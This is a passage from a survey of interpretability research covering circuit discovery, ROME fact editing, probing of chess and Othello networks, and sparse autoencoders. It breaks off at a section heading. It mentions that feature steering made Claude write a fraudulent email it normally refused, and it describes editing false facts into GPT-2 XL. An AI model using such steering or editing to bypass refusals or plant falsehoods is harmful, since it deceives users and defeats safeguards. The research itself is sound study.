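Wang and colleagues checked these roles with further experiments. The S-inhibition heads, for example, seemed to send two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first appeared. The researchers reversed each signal by patching in outputs from altered sentences. Reversing both changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, so the position signal had the larger effect.

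Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should make the model choose the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

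### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task by itself. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. This average keeps what the sentences share, such as their grammar, but removes the information about which name to choose.

The first test, faithfulness, compares the circuit's performance with the whole model's. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only attention heads, because the researchers left the MLP layers running. The model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

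A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still leave out parts the model uses. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the task, either one alone will score as perfectly faithful. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and checks that the two still perform alike. Wang and colleagues' circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference.

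The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For every head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so some heads contribute very little.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have shown that anything was missing. The smaller circuit did much worse on the easier completeness tests.

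### The heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and performance fell by only 5%. Other heads had started raising the logit for "Mary", and the negative name movers had become less negative. They suspected that this came from dropout, a technique also used in AlexNet that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar behaviour when researchers removed whole attention layers from a model recalling facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for about 0.3.

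Some of this may not be repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads already counteract the name movers in the normal model. When researchers remove the name movers, this opposing effect weakens, which looks like repair.

A small drop in performance after ablating a part doesn't prove that the part was unimportant. Removing several parts together can reveal what they contribute, but there are too many combinations to try them all.

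### Where a model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and then restored one internal state at a time.

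Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

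They tested this by trying to change a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one of an MLP layer's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and multiplying it by W gives the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a value v that would make the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that k produces v. In its simplest form, the edit is

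W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, and any key at right angles to k still gives its old value. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit the edit's effect on other keys.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of tests with reworded prompts. For related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer did about as well on the original prompts, but reduced the figure for related subjects to 40.4%.

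These edits come closer to changing a value in Deep Blue than anything researchers could do with concept activation vectors. But each edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME worked best in roughly the middle layers where tracing had found the largest average effects, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for their explanation. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether the match held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to edit each one at several layers.

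Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between tracing effect and editing success at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers researchers normally edit, yet editing those layers still worked. The team also tried other changes, including erasing and strengthening facts, but tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

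They suggest this happens because a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, and a strong edit to one layer can override what the others add. Similarly, a programmer could have cancelled Deep Blue's closed-file bonus by subtracting the same amount elsewhere in the score, even though the bonus wasn't stored there. A successful edit therefore shows that a part of the model can control an answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer normally comes from that part. Tracing still helped find the right token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at others.

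### Automating the search

Finding the name circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the repeated patching. A person still chooses the task, the prompts and the size of the parts. Their program, ACDC, then starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between parts. It replaces the value each connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

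In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These connections included all five types of component in the known circuit. On the name task, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. Results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and performance measure.

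ACDC runs the model separately for each connection it tests, which is slow for large models. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of every connection from slopes, as a gradient heat map does for pixels. A more accurate version averages the slopes over several steps, as integrated gradients does.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Automated searches need a reliable score to optimise. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit with other reasonable methods. They removed connections instead of whole heads, used values from another prompt instead of averages, or removed heads at every position. The circuit's score, originally 87%, rose above 100% with some combinations and fell below zero with others. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than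 the full model does. Even with a single method, scores varied widely between prompts, and the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny network to show why no method is always correct. The network's weights came from a known program that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection supplies only each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the search leaves the connection out of the circuit. If the search sets the value to zero instead, the information about position is lost, so the connection is kept. Which method is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

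The same problem affects circuits in language models. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit with 0.43% of a model's connections and a faithfulness of 0.95. The circuit did poorly when the researchers used zeros or averages as replacement values instead of values from their specially written prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, a proof that a circuit stays faithful for a range of replacement values.

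### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make search methods comparable by fixing the models, tasks and corrupted prompts. They define faithfulness as

f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" means the model with every part ablated. They measure f for circuits of many sizes, up to the whole model, and calculate the average distance from 1. A perfect score is 0.

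| Search method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not tested |
| Attribution patching with averaged slopes | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The attribution method did best on average and sometimes beat exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly on Qwen partly because they could only test it on fewer examples. Exact patching also measures connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

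These scores depend little on very small circuits. Circuits with less than 2% of the connections cover only about 2% of the range of sizes, so a method can score well even if its smallest circuits fail.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. Combining several methods improved results, as did discarding connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The gains weren't universal. The entry that discarded such connections scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 0.14 for the attribution method.

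*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) addresses backup parts with a search that accounts for interactions between components. Across twelve combinations of model and task, its circuits scored 9.1 out of 12 in total for matching the full model, compared with 1.0 for a rival method. The rival's circuits recovered performance at smaller sizes but often exceeded the full model's performance.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

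Researchers can't use a benchmark of real language models to check whether a circuit is correct. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers can train artificial models to contain a known circuit, but a method that succeeds on those may not work on real models.

A network's behaviour may not have a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested networks small enough to search thoroughly and found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation. Patching can therefore show that a part affects the output in a particular test without establishing which algorithm the network uses.

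ACDC can list the connections in a circuit, but someone still has to work out what each part does, such as identifying a head as a "name mover". *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this step still depends largely on people and introduces a benchmark to test whether AI agents can do it.

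## 2021–2025: what has been found inside chess and Othello networks

The neural networks most similar to Deep Blue are chess programs that learned how to judge a position. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program with the same basic design. Researchers know what to look for in these programs because chess players have names for much of what matters in a position, and programmers have written formulas for many of those ideas.

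### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. The search then repeats three steps:

1. From the position on the board, follow moves that have a high probability or have led to good values so far, until reaching a new position.
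2. Run the network on that position.
3. Use the resulting value to update the record of every move that led there.

AlphaZero did this 800 times per move in its training games, a tiny fraction of the number of positions Deep Blue searched, and favoured the move it had tried most often.

Anyone can print a record of AlphaZero's search. It might show that AlphaZero tried a bishop move 500 times and a queen move 200 times, because the positions after the bishop move had an average value of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the queen move. This record is as readable as the log that showed why Deep Blue made its bishop move against Kasparov. But people wrote the terms that produced Deep Blue's scores, while the 0.3 comes from a network with 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations.

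### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, without its search. They took many of the concepts, such as king safety and threats, from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A program could calculate the value of each concept for every position, so nobody had to label the positions by hand.

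The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, typically on 100,000 positions from human games. For concepts with a numerical value c, they scored the probe's predictions ĉ on new positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For comparison, they also probed the raw input and an untrained network.

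For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that probes after the tenth block predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75.

They also predicted AlphaZero's value for a position by weighting the difference in how many of each type of piece the two players had. The best weights settled close to the pieces' usual values after about 128,000 training steps. When the researchers used broader concepts, material mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, saw a similar order in games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen these results. The weights are part of the researchers'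 formula, so changing them would not change how AlphaZero plays.

In all 12 cases where the probe predicted a score far more favourable to White than Stockfish's actual score, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because the two programs search exchanges differently. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next.

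Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to predict at any layer. The probes could use only a few activations, so they may have missed information spread across many squares. Other concepts, including threats, became less predictable in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in another strong chess network, from as much as 85% accuracy in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. The later layers may store this information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or they may no longer contain it. McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into patterns without choosing concepts in advance, but most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

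Knowing which concepts a network represents is not enough to predict its moves. A second AlphaZero training run gave similar probe results, but opening preferences differed between runs. In one common opening, two of four trained networks assigned about 90% probability to the same knight move, while the other two gave it less than 8%.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlation and can't establish whether AlphaZero uses a concept. Researchers tested more directly whether a network uses what it represents with the board game Othello. They changed what a network represented and checked whether its moves changed. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are now legal.

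Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. It learned to continue the lists with moves that were nearly always legal. It could have done this by keeping track of the board or by relying on superficial patterns in the lists. They found that non-linear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, could read the board state from the network's activations. They then altered the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predictions changed accordingly, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts.

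Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe also works if it is trained to detect the right property. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. If a direction gives +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc scores +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is to move. A linear probe for "black" can't use this direction, because the sign of a black disc's score depends on whose turn it is.

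Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could control the Othello network's predictions by adding vectors in the right directions to its activations. This goes further than probing AlphaZero, because they changed a named part of the network's internal state and got the effect they expected.

Networks other than Othello-GPT also learn to represent a board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer model. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Adam Karvonen's work on Chess-GPT, a network trained on lists of chess moves. Chess-GPT also represents the board and uses that representation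 in its computations.

A probe can read the board from inside the network, but this doesn't explain how the network works out what is on each square. Instead of using one general rule for flipping discs, as a programmer would, the network might combine many local rules, each covering a few squares or a particular sequence of moves, and still produce a board that a probe can read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found hints that Othello-GPT has several circuits for predicting legal moves near the end of a game, which would fit a mixture of methods better than a single rule. Local rules might also fail in unusual positions, so the board's accuracy in ordinary games is limited evidence of how the network would handle unusual ones.

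### Does Leela's network look ahead?

McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's network looks one move ahead, since a probe could often detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela's network looks further ahead. The researchers switched off Leela's search, so the network chose each move after running once. Without search, the network is still rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

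This version of Leela is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It handles each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model, so each square has its own residual stream. Researchers can therefore change the activations for one square without directly editing the others.

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues gave the chess network Leela, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, they made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker version. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

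The researchers measured the effect on the right move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands, counting each side's turn as a separate move, lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the square they had changed and the one where the first move lands, the most important square had an average effect of only 0.55.

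One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues set only the attention weight between those two squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had much less effect.

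They also found heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using information about where that piece would land. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given where the first move lands. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Together with the changes to activations and attention, this is good evidence that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one.

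The evidence comes from a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but the weaker network could not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece. The effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. The results show that a network can learn to look ahead, but not how often Leela does so in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues also didn't work out the full algorithm or test whether the network compares several lines of play.

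*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions a chess network "forgets", and argues that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead.

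### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Jenner and colleagues knew which future moves to look for, and McGrath and colleagues started from concepts people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people don't.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" selected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one, it compared the line AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines the search had also examined. It then looked for a direction in the network's activations that used as few activations as possible and gave higher scores to positions in the chosen line than to the matching positions in the worse lines. For example, suppose two positions in the chosen line have activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and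 the matching positions in a worse line have (1, 1) and (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) uses only the first activation, and gives scores of 2 and 3 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the worse one.

Many directions found this way would be useless or would represent something people already know, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they looked for positions where each direction seemed to explain AlphaZero's plan and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a direction only if the weaker version rarely agreed with AlphaZero's moves before this training, which ruled out 97.6% of the directions, and improved on new examples afterwards. Second, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each of the remaining directions better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of them.

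Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
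| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved a quarter of the puzzles before the lessons and almost half afterwards. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without the advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmasters already knew the idea of provoking a weakness, but using it to prepare this kind of sacrifice was unusual.

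Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. It shows that researchers can extract something from a network's activations that helps them choose useful lessons, even when they have no name for it. It is much weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the specific concepts. They solved only four puzzles per concept before the lessons and about four after, so differences in puzzle difficulty could explain many of the individual changes. The grandmasters may also have learned a general habit of looking for the kind of surprising move AlphaZero plays. Weaker versions of AlphaZero improved on unrelated positions as well as on new examples of the concept they had studied, so some of what these puzzles teach is evidently general. A larger study could separate learning the specific concepts from learning the general habit by giving some players lessons from unrelated AlphaZero games.

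### Tracing a missed checkmate

Researchers have also tried to explain why a chess network makes a particular mistake. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. Without search, a newer version of Leela gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%.

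To find out why Leela missed the checkmate, Lin and colleagues trained additional networks to approximate each of its layers as a sum of a few features. Three chess players rated, on a five-point scale, how consistently these features and Leela's own neurons responded to one kind of thing. The features from MLP layers averaged 4.15 and the neurons 2.05. Lin and colleagues traced the missed checkmate to features that gave too much weight to defending a pawn on g2. They supported this explanation by changing features and measuring the effect on the move probabilities.

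They also wrote rules to test whether some of the features were named accurately. A feature for the opponent's knights was active on exactly the right squares. When a feature for threats of checkmate by the opponent's queen was active, it matched its rule 67% of the time, but it was active for only 10% of such threats. Other features may respond to the rest, so knowing what one feature means doesn't show where the network handles every such threat.

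Deep Blue's designers could have corrected a mistake like this by lowering the value of one term. Lin and colleagues could identify features that contributed to Leela's mistake, but they say its computation is not completely understood. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a network design for Leela, describes the behaviour of modern chess engines as opaque even to experts.

Researchers have found that AlphaZero's evaluation roughly follows the usual values of the pieces, and that its network contains information about king safety, threats and many other human concepts. But nobody can break down a particular evaluation, such as 0.3, into a complete list of named contributions, as Deep Blue's designers could with a score. The unidentified contributions may be important to AlphaZero's strength, because many of the concepts researchers have looked for came from the hand-written evaluations of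 the previous generation of chess programs, which AlphaZero reliably beat.

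## 2022–2025: superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in language models seemed to be polysemantic, like the neuron for cats and cars in InceptionV1. If superposition was the cause, researchers might still be able to find the features as directions that combine many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used very small networks to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions.

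### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network takes a list of numbers x, one for each feature, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ in the shorter list, and Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each of these directions. Training reduces the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each feature was absent, with a value of zero, in a chosen share of the examples, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They called data with mostly absent features sparse. Real text is probably sparse too, since very few words refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

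With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was absent:

| Each feature is absent | What the network stored | Chance of two or more features at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles | 100% |
| 80% of the time | Four features, in two opposite pairs | 26% |
| 90% of the time | All five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon | 8% |

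In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Suppose all five directions have length 1, there is no bias b, and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Measuring h along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the network outputs the correct value for feature 1 but also outputs 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, which are absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

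The squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. Without ReLU, the two values of −0.81 would also count, and the error would be 1.5. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the other three. The error would then be 0 when a stored feature is present and 1 when a dropped one is, an average of 0.6 if all five matter equally. Storing all five therefore gives a lower error than dropping three only if the network uses ReLU.

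A negative bias can remove the remaining interference. If the directions have length 1.20 and b is −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours as 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. But the same bias reduces a feature 1 value of 0.5 to 0.28. Training produced a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

The errors are much larger when two features are present at once. With directions of length 1 and no bias, features 1 and 3 largely cancel when both are present at full strength, because they point 144° apart. The network then outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. Sparsity matters because, if such combinations are rare, these occasional large errors add up to less than the error from leaving out three features altogether.

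A large network's layers have far more than two dimensions. At most n directions can all be at right angles to each other in n dimensions, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

### From toy networks to real ones

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small networks trained in an ordinary way. They also trained networks to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, showing that such networks can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. As sparsity increased, features switched abruptly between being dropped, overlapping and having their own dimension. The researchers suspected that the neat pentagons and other shapes were partly peculiar to their toy networks.

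The evidence about real networks was indirect. The toy networks had some neurons with one meaning and some with several, as real networks do. InceptionV1 also has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer. But the researchers had designed the toy data to have sparse features that outnumbered the neurons, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against.

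Polysemantic neurons can also form without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so features could not overlap, and the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a network of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is thus consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. In October 2026, Cammarata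 argued that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues gave up on training language models without polysemantic neurons and instead looked for features in an ordinary trained model, using a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection, called a dictionary. The first network's weights stay fixed while the SAE is trained.

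1. The SAE takes the activations x of one layer at one token. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where eᵢ and cᵢ are weights that the SAE learns. Most strengths should come out as zero.
2. The dictionary holds a direction dᵢ for each feature, also learned. It usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons.
3. The SAE multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations: x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.
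4. Training adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction dᵢ prevents tiny strengths and very long directions from making the penalty negligible.

Suppose two neurons output (0.31, 0.95), which is the direction of one corner of the pentagon. A dictionary with one entry per neuron can reconstruct this with strengths of 0.31 and 0.95, which gives a penalty of 1.26λ. A dictionary that contains the direction needs one entry with a strength of 1, which gives a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favours directions that often occur in the activations, even when no neuron corresponds to them.

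The penalty also makes strengths too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If the right strength is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.9, because lowering the strength from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error.

The SAE is trained without labels, so a person or a language model has to work out what each of its features responds to.

### Thousands of features from 512 neurons

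Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied a 4,096-feature dictionary most closely.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. The researchers could not have found the feature by looking at neurons one at a time, because only one example contained Arabic across the 20 strongest examples for every neuron. When they held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic text. A second transformer,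 trained from different random weights, had a very similar feature.

To check whether such features were typical, one of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons look clear when judged only by their strongest examples. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented. The language model Claude also wrote descriptions of features and neurons, then used them to judge which tokens each one would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

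The SAE recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. For the 79% figure, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the model's loss rose by 21% as much as when they set all the activations to zero. Both figures measure what the whole dictionary preserves, including any features that nobody can interpret.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

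A one-layer model is a very weak language model, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. The team trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million in use.

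The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. For some of the features, the researchers asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score about 1,000 examples of each feature's activity from 0 to 3 for how well they matched the feature's description. Examples with strong activations matched well, but the match got worse as activations weakened. The Golden Gate feature also responds weakly to other bridges and other sights in San Francisco.

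The researchers then steered the model by holding a feature at a chosen strength c while it wrote. This changes the residual stream to

x_new = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

If the feature's strength is normally 0 and c is 5, the change adds five times the feature's direction. When the Golden Gate feature was set to ten times its highest observed strength, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version.

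A feature for errors in code responded to a misspelled variable, division by zero and other bugs in several programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they turned it far down on faulty code, Claude predicted the result the code would have given without the bug. Steering with another feature made Claude write a fraudulent email that it would normally refuse to write.

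These edits resemble changing one of Deep Blue's values, since each had the effect that the feature's name suggested. But strengths several times the maximum never occur naturally, so the edits show what a direction can do without showing how much Claude normally relies on it. Setting features to zero gives better evidence of that reliance. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Claude is more likely to continue with "sad" than "happy". The two features that contributed most to this were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

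### What GPT-4 loses

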